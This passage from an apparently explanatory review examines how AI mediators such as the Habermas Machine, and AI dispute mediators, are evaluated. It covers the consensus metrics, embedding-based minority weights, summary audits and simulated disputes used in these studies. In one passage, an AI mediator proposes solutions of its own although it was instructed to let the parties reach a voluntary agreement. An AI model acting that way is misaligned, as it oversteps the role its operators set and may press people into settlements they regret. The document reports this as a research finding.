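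The direct test, with separate groups for each mediator, would need to be large. The three main cohorts averaged about 116 groups each, and their estimates of the rise had standard errors of 1.5 to 1.9 points. With two arms of that size, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference between mediators only if it were at least about 7 points, nearly as large as the whole effect. To detect that one mediator produced half as much convergence as the other, they would need around 350 groups per mediator, or some 3,500 participants in addition to the mediators, well over the total in all the 2024 evaluation experiments. Measuring the distance between opinions instead of counting sides might reduce the number needed, because it would register smaller movements.

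### Whether agreement is the right goal

Several critics think the study would have measured the wrong thing even with perfect controls. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine makes agreement a necessary outcome of deliberation. On his account, the machine has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement, so its design rules out a discussion in which people discover that two positions can't be reconciled. He thinks such a discussion can be valuable because it may still improve the quality of public argument and make whatever decision follows more legitimate.

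He also claims that the machine's designers have misread Habermas, after whom they named it. In a 2022 article, Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas requires people to enter a discussion willing to be convinced and not merely determined to impose their position. This orientation towards agreement is a condition of honest argument, but honest argument can still end in disagreement without anything having gone wrong. Any outcome also has to remain open to challenge, which a finished group statement may discourage.

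Alessandro Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), is more sympathetic and accepts that AI can benefit deliberation. But he questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, including whether it is morally inclusive and in what sense it is rational. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, he argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another, and he reads Habermas much as Palomo Hernández does.

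Part of this criticism overstates what the machine does. It always produces a text, but members can reject the text, which can also say that the group disagrees. In the compulsory-voting round, one member still disagreed at the end and the procedure finished normally. Palomo Hernández worked only from the designers' publications, as he acknowledges, and did not study how groups used the machine.

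The criticism is more convincing when applied to the group agreement index. A group might split 3–2 over assisted dying and still split 3–2 after an hour, even though each side now understands that the other is worried about something real, and all five agree that the dispute depends on whether safeguards would hold. The index would stay at 20. If one member of the minority had given in out of boredom, it would have risen by 40 points.

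Palomo Hernández also writes that, because participants never argued with one another, the change in their opinions can't be due to an exchange of arguments among peers. He attributes it to a potential agreement that the machine imposed on them. "Imposed" is too strong for a text that people could criticise and vote down, but the control cohort gives his worry some support. People who read their peers' reasons in their peers' own words did not converge, whereas people who read a text selected for its predicted popularity did. The machine may have presented the reasons more clearly than the participants had, or people may have gone along with what looked like the group's verdict. Only the first would help deliberation, but the index rises equally in both cases.

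### Attitudes towards the other side

In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, makes the more practical complaint that the 2024 study did not measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed. Deliberation is supposed to build respect, trust and empathy, and he suspects this happens mainly through the friction of dealing with people face to face. He argues that without measuring these attitudes, one can't tell whether the machine resolves tensions or finds wording that hides them, creating an "illusion of consensus".

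The study's surveys answer a small part of this. Tessler and colleagues report in their essay that participants often said they had learned about the issue and other viewpoints. But people can learn what their opponents think and still despise them for it. Researchers could easily have asked participants before and after how warmly they felt towards people on the other side, or whether they would be willing to discuss a second topic with the same group.

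The essay treats it as an open empirical question whether a good proposal needs trust, empathy or reciprocity among the participants. Tessler and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the purpose, since trust may matter more for resolving a conflict than for agreeing on the text of a document. They note that even a popular policy may fail if the people who must carry it out don't trust one another. They weigh this against the interests of people who are absent, since a face-to-face meeting benefits the few who attend, while its decisions may affect thousands of others.

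### The designers' account of common ground

The 2026 essay builds on the 2024 article's point that a group statement need not express a single view. Tessler and colleagues take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means propositions people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. They describe several forms it can take.

- The group may state values that all its members share.
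- It may record that the members agree on X and disagree on Y, which gives a later meeting its agenda.
- The members may reach a "meta-consensus", in which they accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, though some of them would have preferred a different one.

This is a good answer to the claim that the machine can only manufacture unanimity. It also makes the index less relevant, because a group could both agree on a list of its disagreements and reach a meta-consensus without anyone changing sides or the group's score rising. The 2024 article is consistent with this, since it treats finding common ground and reducing division as separate research questions. Readers are more likely to confuse the two, because a rising line on a chart is the easiest result to remember.

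If meta-consensus is the goal, researchers should measure it. They could ask members who disagree with a statement whether they would still accept it as the group's decision, and compare the answers for human and AI mediators. They could also ask each member to list the points that still divide the group, and count how many appear on everyone's list. The essay mentions another possible measure, intersubjective consistency, which is roughly the extent to which members who share underlying concerns also favour the same options. If members get better at working out what their own values imply, a group can become more consistent in this sense while remaining split.

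### Scoring the quality of a discussion

Researchers can also avoid treating agreement as success by judging the discussion itself. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, making people work to qualify for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

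The experiment tests preparation for a discussion rather than mediation. Before meeting their group, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered much the same questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. No AI took part in the discussions that followed, nobody wrote a group statement, and there was no human mediator for comparison.

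To score the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme from 2003 for political debates. Their version has seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Taking part in the conversation |
| Level of justification | How fully a speaker gives reasons |
| Content of justification | What kind of reasons they are |
| Respect for groups | Treatment of the people whom the policy affects |
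| Respect for demands | Treatment of what others are asking for |
| Respect for counterarguments | Treatment of objections |
| Consensus-building | Constructive proposals for agreement |

A language model first decided whether each message was relevant to the policy, then scored the relevant ones on all seven dimensions. It did this three times per message. The researchers averaged the three scores on each dimension, added the seven averages, and took the mean over all relevant messages in a group.

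Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62 per cent of them did better than the median control group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone, and reflecting alone had no detectable effect. The benefit was concentrated in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy, which scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the control groups. No single dimension differed significantly from the control, so the data can't show which aspect of the discussions improved most.

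Li and colleagues also measured the attitudes that Sætra found missing. After the reflection stage, participants who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and a better understanding of opponents' reasons (by about 0.17) than those who had reflected alone. Most such differences faded once everyone had taken part in a discussion.

The most useful finding for research on mediation is that the chatbot affected quality but barely changed how far opinions moved overall. Over the whole experiment, participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 after solitary reflection and 0.79 in the control group. Researchers who measured only this movement would have concluded that the chatbot made no difference. The chatbot mainly affected when opinions changed, with more of the movement happening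 before the discussion began.

The researchers also measured convergence, using the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group. During the discussion, this distance shrank by 0.37 points in the control groups, 0.45 after solitary reflection and 0.56 with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may prepare people to build deeper consensus. But they report no test of the difference between conditions, and judging by the published p-values, the 0.19-point gap between the chatbot and control groups could easily be due to chance. Opinions converged in the control groups too, so convergence in the chatbot groups alone wouldn't show that the chatbot had an effect. And because every group had a discussion, the experiment can't show how much opinions would have narrowed if people had only answered the questions again.

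Discussion-quality scores can also mislead. In this experiment, Google's language model Gemma 4 both ran the reflective conversations and judged the discussions. Participants who had just spent seven minutes talking with it may have picked up phrases or habits of argument that it tends to score highly. The researchers report good agreement when they compared its scores with those of a different Google model and had people check a random sample of 108 messages. A more convincing check would have people who don't know which condition each discussion came from score enough whole discussions to test whether the difference of 0.31 appears in their scores too.

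The scoring probably also favours long messages, because one message can collect points on all seven dimensions. Someone who spread the same argument over three short messages would get a lower average. The scheme favours agreement as well, since it rewards consensus-building. Palomo Hernández could fairly object that a participant who patiently explained why no compromise was possible would lose points on that measure.

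To apply the method to mediators, researchers would have to change the study design, because Habermas Machine groups hold no discussion that could be scored. Half of the groups could receive a statement written by a human mediator and half a statement written by the machine, and each group could discuss its statement for ten minutes after the final vote. The scores would show which mediator's statements led to higher-scoring discussions, including in groups that still disagreed at the end.

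## Measuring how far the statement represents the minority

Researchers who want to know how a minority fared have to measure separately how much of its view the statement includes, whether its members endorse the statement, and whether they later give up their position. Suppose four members of a group oppose compulsory voting and the fifth, Dana, supports it. She might reject a mediator's statement that sets out her reasons at length but sides with the others, yet endorse a very courteous one that barely mentions her view. In either case, she may or may not have changed her mind by the end of the session.

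Tessler and colleagues measured what the text contained and how opinions moved. In their article, they report endorsement for all members together, but not for the minority separately.

### Placing opinions on a line

The text measure uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Tessler and colleagues used Sentence-T5, which produces 768 numbers for each passage. They calculated the minority's weight in five steps.

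1. Turn every opinion and every group statement into a vector.
2. Do the same for a plain yes and a plain no to the question, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes."
3. Project each opinion and statement onto the straight line between the plain no and the plain yes. The nearest point on the line is the text's position.
4. Divide the members into a majority and a minority by their own ratings of the issue, not by what they wrote.
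5. Model the statement's position as a weighted mix of the members' positions, and add up the weights of the minority members.

If y, n and t are the vectors for the plain yes, the plain no and some other text, and m is the midpoint between y and n, then

position(t) = 2 (t − m)·(y − n) / |y − n|²

puts the plain no at −1 and the plain yes at +1. Any other scale would do as well. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so stretching or shifting the scale leaves them unchanged.

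In a simplified case, four members have positions of +0.5, the dissenter has a position of −0.6, and the group statement lands at +0.17. If w is the dissenter's weight, then

0.5 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.17,

which gives w = 0.33 / 1.1 = 0.30. The dissenter is one member in five, a share of 0.20, so the statement draws on this person's position more than on anyone else's. Had all five counted equally, it would have landed at +0.28.

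Real groups are harder to analyse because the four majority members hold four different positions. One statement then gives one equation with five unknown weights, and many sets of weights solve it. Tessler and colleagues therefore pooled groups and used regression to find the weights that best reproduced all their statements. They did this separately for each kind of split, such as 4–1 and 3–2, and averaged the results. The published weight is therefore an average over many groups. An average of 0.30 could mean that every dissenter received 0.30, or that half received 0.60 and the other half received zero.

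### Minority weights before and after criticism

Of the 1,047 main-cohort rounds, 803 began with disagreement. In those rounds, the minority's weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, matching its average share of the members, and 0.36 in the revised statements (95 per cent interval about 0.30 to 0.42). The increase of 0.07 means the statement moved towards the minority by 7 per cent of the distance between the two sides, which is a small concession.

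Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves the minority's way. They argue that members' preference for revised statements shows that the machine was finding common ground, not just swinging from one side to the other. That would be convincing if both sides preferred the revisions, but the overall figures of 64 to 68 per cent don't establish this. If every minority member in a divided group chose the revised statement and the majority split evenly, the revised statement would get

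0.29 + 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65

of the votes. Such a lopsided pattern is unlikely. Reporting the preference separately for each side would rule it out.

Vagueness can also raise the minority's weight. In the simplified case, a statement that there are good arguments on both sides would score near 0, which would give the dissenter a weight of 0.45 even though the statement contains nothing the dissenter wrote. Some of the increase after the critique round could come from added qualifications of this kind. The finding that 96 per cent of the group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions also means little, because a text without substance would usually fall within that range too.

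The article gives minority weights only for the machine's statements, so the text measure can't be used to compare the machine with human mediators. A person who gave all five opinions equal attention would also score 0.29 on average. The only published evidence for the comparison comes from third-party raters, whose ratings showed no detectable difference in how far the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

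Scoring the human mediators' statements would require no new participants, because the researchers already had the opinions of the groups for which the mediators wrote about 300 statements. But only about 230 of the rounds that produced those statements would have been divided. If the standard error falls with the square root of the number of divided rounds, as it usually does, it would be nearly 0.06 for each mediator's weight, and the comparison could easily miss a difference of 0.1 between the two weights.

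### What a single line leaves out

Tessler and colleagues compared the position scores with participants' own ratings of the issue and found a correlation of 0.64, which means the scores account for about 41 per cent of the variance in the ratings. This shows that the scores reflect people's stances, but the score for any one opinion could be quite inaccurate.

Random errors would pull the regression towards giving every member the same weight, because independent errors cancel best when the weight is spread evenly. Equal weights for all members give the minority a proportional weight, so these errors would make a mediator look more proportional than it is. If the other 59 per cent is all random error, which is a pessimistic assumption, a rough calculation suggests that the errors would hide a quarter to a third of any departure from proportionality. The minority's true weight in the revised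 statements would then be 0.38 or 0.39, compared with the published 0.36. A mediator that really gave a 29 per cent minority a weight of 0.20 would seem to give it 0.22 or 0.23.

The errors may not be random, because encoders respond to wording as well as to opinion. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested how well several encoders predict people's preferences. For two statements that a participant had rated differently, they checked whether the preferred one had a vector more similar to that of the participant's own text. Across 11 datasets from online deliberations, a version of Sentence-T5 got 65.2 per cent of these comparisons right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

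GPT-4o then rewrote participants' opinions in two ways, first as a paraphrase and then as a version that reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. In 875 such cases, Sentence-T5 rated the paraphrase as closer to the original only 48.3 per cent of the time, and the other three encoders did far worse. For example, one participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Sentence-T5 gave a similarity of only 0.82 to a paraphrase, but 0.87 to a version saying that it should be illegal because religion does have a place there.

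This result damages the 2024 study less than it seems to, because Blair and colleagues compared whole vectors, while Tessler and colleagues used only the direction from no to yes. The two reference sentences Tessler and colleagues used share most of their words, so much of the effect of wording should cancel out. Blair and colleagues also found that projecting the vectors onto a few directions per topic works very well, and in the example above it reversed the ranking decisively. However, they learned those directions from participants' votes, not from two sentences. A line between "I agree" and "I disagree" might partly measure how negatively people write. Researchers could test this by reversing the stance of real opinions while keeping their wording, and checking whether the positions change sign.

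Even a perfect line would leave out people's reasons. Dana may support compulsory voting because poorer people vote less and politicians ignore them. A statement that mentions "some support for fines" and one that explains her worry about poorer voters could fall at the same point on the line, but only the second represents her. The line also has no obvious place for the idea of spending money on turnout, which the machine proposed and no member had mentioned. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new syntheses and framings.

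*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes measures that would keep more of the content. One, called erasure, finds the clause of the statement most similar to each important criticism that participants raised, and adds a penalty that grows as the similarity falls. Another compares the statement with a version written without a given contribution, to see which clauses change. Neither has been tested in an experiment yet, and erasure depends on the kind of similarity that failed in Blair and colleagues' hard cases. For example, a clause that rejected Dana's argument in her own words might count as representing it. The second measure seems more promising because it depends less on judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

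### Whether minority members endorse the text

The machine's 56 per cent share of choices in the human-mediator experiment could hide a poor result with minorities. If minority members made up 29 per cent of a set of divided groups, the machine could reach that figure with 65 per cent of the majority's choices and only 34 per cent of the minority's:

0.71 × 0.65 + 0.29 × 0.34 ≈ 0.56.

The AI mediator could also have done equally well with both sides, or better with the minority. Breaking the results down by side would show whether it was the better choice for the people with the most to lose from a majority decision. This analysis needs no encoder, because each member's side and choice are already in the data. It is the most useful analysis of minority representation that the 2024 article leaves out.

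The Habermas Machine also depends on predicting what minority members will accept. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues compare the reward model's predictions to voting and argue that fairness requires the model to be equally accurate for everyone. They worry that it may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. The simulated election may then count a vote that such a person would not have cast. Researchers could test for unequal accuracy by comparing predicted with actual rankings separately for minority and majority members.

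They also note that the system prevented exact repetition but did nothing else to ensure varied drafts. If all 16 drafts side with the majority, accurate predictions for the minority won't help much.

Some researchers measure how badly a statement serves the worst-off member rather than how well it serves the minority. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* does this with a perplexity score. This kind of measure detects a neglected individual even when everyone in the group gives the same yes-or-no answer, but the worst-off member may belong to the majority.

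According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of using language models in democratic discussion, participants' endorsement of a statement may show only that the model found a framing that scores well with people who start from different views, not that they have taken one another's perspectives into account. Dana might accept a statement because it is vague about fines. Asking her what the statement commits the group to would reveal this better than asking how strongly she agrees.

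### Which side gained members

In the main cohorts, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the statements did not simply favour the majority, though they acknowledge that opinion shifted towards the majority overall.

Two simple models of how people change sides help in judging the size of this difference. In the first, members switch by mistake, and the minority grows more often than the majority because the larger side makes most of the mistakes. In the second, a random member copies the side of another random member. In a 4–1 group, the chance that a majority member copies the dissenter is 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5, and the chance that the dissenter copies a majority member is 1/5 × 1 = 1/5, so both sides grow equally often. The same is true of a 3–2 group.

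In the study, when a side grew, it was the majority side in 53 to 62 per cent of cases. This is more than either model predicts, so there was some pull towards the majority, though not a strong one, beyond members picking up views from one another at random.

The difference looks larger when measured per person. If each case of growth was one person changing sides, minority members were roughly three times as likely to switch as majority members. Random copying alone would make them about two and a half times as likely, because they have more opponents to copy. Their higher rate of switching is therefore weak evidence of unfair pressure, though they may still feel pressured.

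Tessler and colleagues also recoded the ratings so that higher numbers meant stronger support for the majority's position, and these ratings rose in all three cohorts. In the first cohort the coefficient was 0.52, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7 if it is in log-odds like the study's other rating models. However, this measure rises both when a dissenter gives up a position, moving from 2 to 5, and when a majority member only becomes more certain, moving from 5 to 6. Researchers would have to report the two sides separately to show what happened to the minority.

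### The test for exposure to majority-leaning statements

Members read several statements in each round, and they might have moved towards the majority simply because most of those statements favoured it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues measured what fraction of each group's statements fell on the majority side of the members' median position on the line. They then checked whether groups with a larger fraction moved further towards the majority.

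They found no significant relationship. The coefficient was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.08 to 0.20. They infer that any shift towards the majority came from the statements' contents rather than mere exposure to the majority's view.

Using the median makes this test weaker than it seems, because in a divided group of five the median opinion normally belongs to a member of the majority. In the simplified case the median is +0.5, so the statement at +0.17 and one at +0.28, which weights everyone equally, both count as leaning towards the minority, although they support the majority's answer. The test can therefore show whether people's opinions moved towards statements more extreme than a typical majority member's view. It provides little evidence about statements that support the majority in milder terms, which a proportional mediator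 would mostly write.

Comparing groups would also reveal little if nearly every group read statements that sided with the majority, because there would be few unaffected groups to compare them with. Errors in the positions would weaken any relationship further. The statements were also not assigned at random, so other differences between groups could create or hide a relationship. A persuasive dissenter may have both made a group's statements more balanced and kept the group from moving as far towards the majority. A firmly committed majority may have produced one-sided statements but had no room to move further.

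A similar test in the virtual citizens' assembly measured whether groups moved towards agreeing with a proposal when the machine's statements leaned that way. The coefficient was 0.11, with the same standard error of 0.07, and was again not significant. Both estimates are in the direction that an influence would produce, so together they give little reason to rule one out, though neither is good evidence that it exists.

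An experiment could better test whether the lean of the text causes groups to move towards the majority. The machine writes many drafts for each group, so researchers could randomly assign groups to see either the drafts closest to the majority or those closest to the minority. If both sets of groups moved equally far towards the majority, the lean of the text would not be the cause. The same design would work with human mediators if several people wrote for each group.

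### Audits of larger deliberations

The strongest evidence that minorities are neglected comes from summaries of much larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* audited 18 language models on two questions, one about US tariff policy and the other about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 people in the United States wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions. A judge model that the researchers had trained on human ratings then scored how well the summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

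Every model represented self-described minorities less well than other people. The researchers also identified minorities automatically, by picking out opinions whose vectors were unusually far from their neighbours'. As a control, they divided the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes.

| How the researchers defined the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
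| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| Random selection | 0.001 to 0.002 across the control | |

The random control shows that group size did not cause the gaps. A gap of 0.08 equals about two-thirds of a step on the human raters' five-point scale, which is noticeable, while a gap of 0.02 is very small.

The gaps may have causes other than neglect. People who thought their view was unusual often wrote that they were unsure, and the judge may give a vague opinion a low score whatever the summary contains. Opinions with unusual content are by definition far from most other texts, so they will usually be far from a summary too. One participant used AI to help with fermenting kombucha, and a good summary of 1,000 opinions could reasonably leave this out. The two definitions of a minority also picked out almost entirely different people, with an overlap below ten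 per cent.

The judge model is another source of doubt. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, better than the roughly 0.20 of the best general-purpose model but far from close agreement. If the judge makes larger errors on unusual opinions, those errors account for some of the gap.

The audit does not contradict the Habermas Machine's proportional weights, because the two studies apply different standards. In the simplified case, a proportional statement lands at +0.28, which is 0.22 from each majority member and 0.88 from the dissenter. This is exactly fair by the 2024 study's standard because everyone has equal weight, but the statement is four times as far from the dissenter as from each majority member, which is a gap by the audit's standard. Anyone who reports that a mediator "represents minorities fairly" needs to specify which standard they mean.

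Minorities can also be poorly represented for reasons unrelated to how unusual their views are. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise debates in the European Parliament. They extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the original speech. This let them separate omission, in which the summary leaves out what someone said, from misrepresentation, in which it falsely attributes something to them. The 2024 position line can't distinguish the two, because either may place the statement far from the dissenter.

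The summaries tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties more accurately than others. The differences between parties came mainly from omissions. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately before combining the results reduced the bias against the middle of the debate, but the differences between parties and languages remained.

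These problems are less likely with five short opinions in one language, but they would matter if the Habermas Machine worked with hundreds of people, as its designers hope. Both audits compare language models with one another, so they can't show whether a person would neglect fewer speakers. Human note-takers also get tired in the middle of a long debate, and applying Cunningham and colleagues' method to human summaries of the same debates could measure how much this matters.

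## Comparing mediators in simulated disputes

When two parties have opposed claims, their approval of a text is a weak measure of how well mediation worked. Researchers who study disputes instead measure whether the parties settled, their joint gain, how angry they became, and how they felt about the dispute afterwards.

Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) explain why findings about ordinary bargaining may not apply to disputes in *KODIS*, a collection of disputes that paid participants acted out by text. People haggling over a car hope to make a deal and can go elsewhere if they don't, whereas people in a dispute are already tied together by something that has gone wrong. Anger often wins concessions in bargaining but tends to provoke more anger in a dispute. About 18 per cent of the disputes between two people ended in impasse, compared with 3.5 per cent of the conversations in a similar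 bargaining collection.

They measured satisfaction with the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire about how participants felt about the outcome, the fairness of the process, their relationship with the other party and their own conduct, such as whether they lost face. They cite earlier research that found these feelings predict later negotiating decisions better than the economic result does.

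### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used the same scenario to compare an AI mediator with human mediators in live disputes. A buyer ordered what they believed was a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They must settle the refund (none, partial or full), whether each removes their review, and who, if anyone, apologises.

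In the experiment, 164 people in the United States played the seller, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played every buyer. Each pair had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in on a scale of one to ten after each message from the buyer or seller, and the larger GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above seven. The human mediators were 50 crowdworkers who handled one dispute each.

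The human and AI mediators worked from nearly the same instructions. They were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if the conversation became hostile, reached a deadlock or rested on a misunderstanding, if one side demanded something impossible, or if someone asked for help. Both could also see figures for how much each party cared about each issue. A real mediator has to find this out from people who may have reasons to hide it. Giving both the same figures was fair, but it made finding a good trade closer to arithmetic, which probably suited a language model better than a crowdworker following a chat.

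Everyone received $3.50. Sellers could earn up to $3 more, depending on how well the agreement met their goals. If the parties agreed, mediators earned an extra $1.50 to $3, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the agreement achieved. Once the parties had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a deal or walk away. If either walked away, nobody got a bonus.

### Points and integrative potential

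Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues according to how much they cared about them. Party a's score for an agreement is

U_a = Σ w(i, a) × ℓ(i, a), summed over the issues i,

where w(i, a) is the number of points that party a put on issue i, and ℓ(i, a) is how far the agreement favours that party on the issue, from 0 to 1. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides. Walking away scores zero. The two parties' scores added together are the joint points.

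Integrative potential is how much two disputants can both gain by trading issues that they value differently. If B and S are the lists of points for the buyer and the seller, then

IP = 1 − (B · S) / (|B| |S|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 if both parties divide their points in the same proportions, which gives an integrative potential of 0. If every issue matters to at most one party, the fraction is 0 and the integrative potential is 1.

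The GPT-4o buyer always had the same weights, which the researchers based on the average human buyer in KODIS. The sellers chose their own weights, which averaged as follows.

| Issue | Buyer | Average seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review | 14 | 30.3 |
| Seller's review | 16 | 15.7 |
| Apology | 13 | 15.1 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results gives 3,089. The lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of squares) are 62.2 and 53.9, so

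IP = 1 − 3,089 / (62.2 × 53.9) ≈ 0.08.

By this measure, the buyer and an average seller have little to trade, because both care most about the refund. The most obvious trade is for the seller to give a refund and the buyer to remove their review, since the buyer cares more about the refund and the seller cares more about that review.

The average integrative potential of the disputes was probably higher than the 0.08 calculated from average weights. Sellers differed widely (the standard deviation of their refund weight was 20.4), and averaging their weights cancels out the differences that make trades possible. For example, if one seller's weights are 20, 50, 15 and 15 and another's are 58, 10, 16 and 16, their average is almost the same as in the table. But the first seller's integrative potential with this buyer is 0.37 and the second's is close to zero, for an average of about 0.19.

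The formula is also a rough guide to how much a mediator could add. Under the weights, each side scores points for receiving an apology and loses none for giving one, so two apologies benefit both. With the average seller, the joint points are 131 if there is a full refund, both reviews come down and both parties apologise, and 69 if there is no refund, both reviews stay up and nobody apologises. A mediator could therefore nearly double the joint points in a dispute whose integrative potential is only 0.08. A seller who cared only about the refund would also have an integrative potential of 0.08 with this buyer, although that seller could concede every other issue without losing points.

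### Settlements

The AI mediator's disputes had the lowest impasse rate and the human mediators' had the highest.

| Condition | Settled | Walked away | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The differences are not statistically significant. If the mediator had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). The gap of 10.7 percentage points between the AI and human mediators has a 95 per cent interval from about 8 points in the human mediators' favour to 30 in the AI's. So the AI mediator may prevent many impasses or none. If the true gap were 10.7 points, researchers would need about 340 disputes per mediator to have a good chance of detecting it.

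The AI buyer probably had more effect on settlement than any mediator did. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reports 98 disputes in the same scenario between two people, with a crowdworker mediating. About 20 per cent ended in impasse, compared with 58 per cent when crowdworkers mediated between a person and GPT-4o. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. Hale and Gratch chose an AI buyer partly because many human buyers don't show anger, and they wanted disputes that needed mediation. The resulting disputes did need it, but they may be of a kind that two people would seldom have.

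An AI buyer may also respond to a mediator differently from a person. GPT-4o might have readily accepted compromises that GPT-5 suggested, either because language models tend to be agreeable or because two models from the same company write in similar ways. The seller would then have faced an easier opponent, and the experiment would overstate how well the AI mediator persuades people. Or GPT-4o might have followed its instructions so rigidly that no mediator could have changed its position, and the experiment would understate what mediators can do. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their results may not generalise to disputes between two people.

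Some studies replace all the disputants with models. *ProMediate* (2025) simulates negotiations among several parties and compares two AI mediators. In its hardest setting, the one designed to be socially intelligent raised a measure of consensus by 10.65 per cent, and the generic one raised it by 7.01 per cent. Whether human disputants would react the same way is unknown.

### Trades and joint gains

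Hale and Gratch also tested whether the AI mediator helped more when there was more to trade, meaning when integrative potential was higher. They fitted a regression to the disputes with an AI or human mediator, predicting points from the mediator, the integrative potential and the interaction between the two. For joint points, the interaction was 0.37 (p = 0.056, 95 per cent interval roughly −0.01 to 0.75), so the AI's advantage grew by 0.37 standard deviations of joint points for each standard deviation increase in integrative potential.

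This result, which the researchers call marginally significant, is too uncertain to support their claim that AI mediators "expand the pie". The interaction was significant for the seller's points (0.39, p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (0.27, p = 0.16), and one result just under 0.05 is weak evidence when researchers test three related outcomes. The seller's result does at least concern a human's gains, whereas half of the "joint" gain went to a language model with assigned preferences.

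Scoring an impasse as zero makes the joint points harder to interpret, because a mediator can raise the average by settling more disputes. Suppose every agreement was worth 120 joint points, whoever mediated. At the observed settlement rates, the AI's disputes would average 63 points and the human mediators' 50, even though the AI had found no better trades. If the AI's advantage in settlements was larger in disputes with high integrative potential, that alone could produce the interaction. Researchers could report the points from settled disputes separately, but with only 50 settlements in total, the estimates would be imprecise.

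The regression also left out the disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show whether the AI helped sellers find trades or the crowdworkers hindered them. The difference matters to a company that currently offers its customers no mediation.

The mediators differed much more clearly in what they wrote. They could step in after every message from the buyer or seller. The AI suggested a trade at 38 per cent of these opportunities and the human mediators at 7 per cent, although the AI averaged only slightly more messages per dispute (7.1 against 6.2). One AI message proposed two packages: a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both reviews updated in either case. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to make some compromises.

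A language model did the coding and may have recognised a trade more easily when GPT-5 stated it explicitly, but the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain it. Hale and Gratch suggest that proposing trades may have led to better agreements, but say that confirming this will take further studies. One such study could let the AI mediator calm people and clarify misunderstandings in every dispute, but propose trades in only half.

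Some mediators would also object to so many proposals. Under many guidelines, a mediator should help the parties reach their own solution and not impose one. Hale and Gratch recognise that their AI tends towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions, even though they told it to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. Someone who accepts the AI's package because it sounds official may regret it later, and points awarded at the moment of agreement don't measure that regret.

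### Emotion scored by a model

Hale and Gratch measured emotion with a method from *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025). A language model, here GPT-4.1, read each message with the conversation before it and divided a total of 1 among six emotions and a neutral category. For example, it gave "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral. The researchers added the scores for anger, fear and sadness into one negative score and compared the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention.

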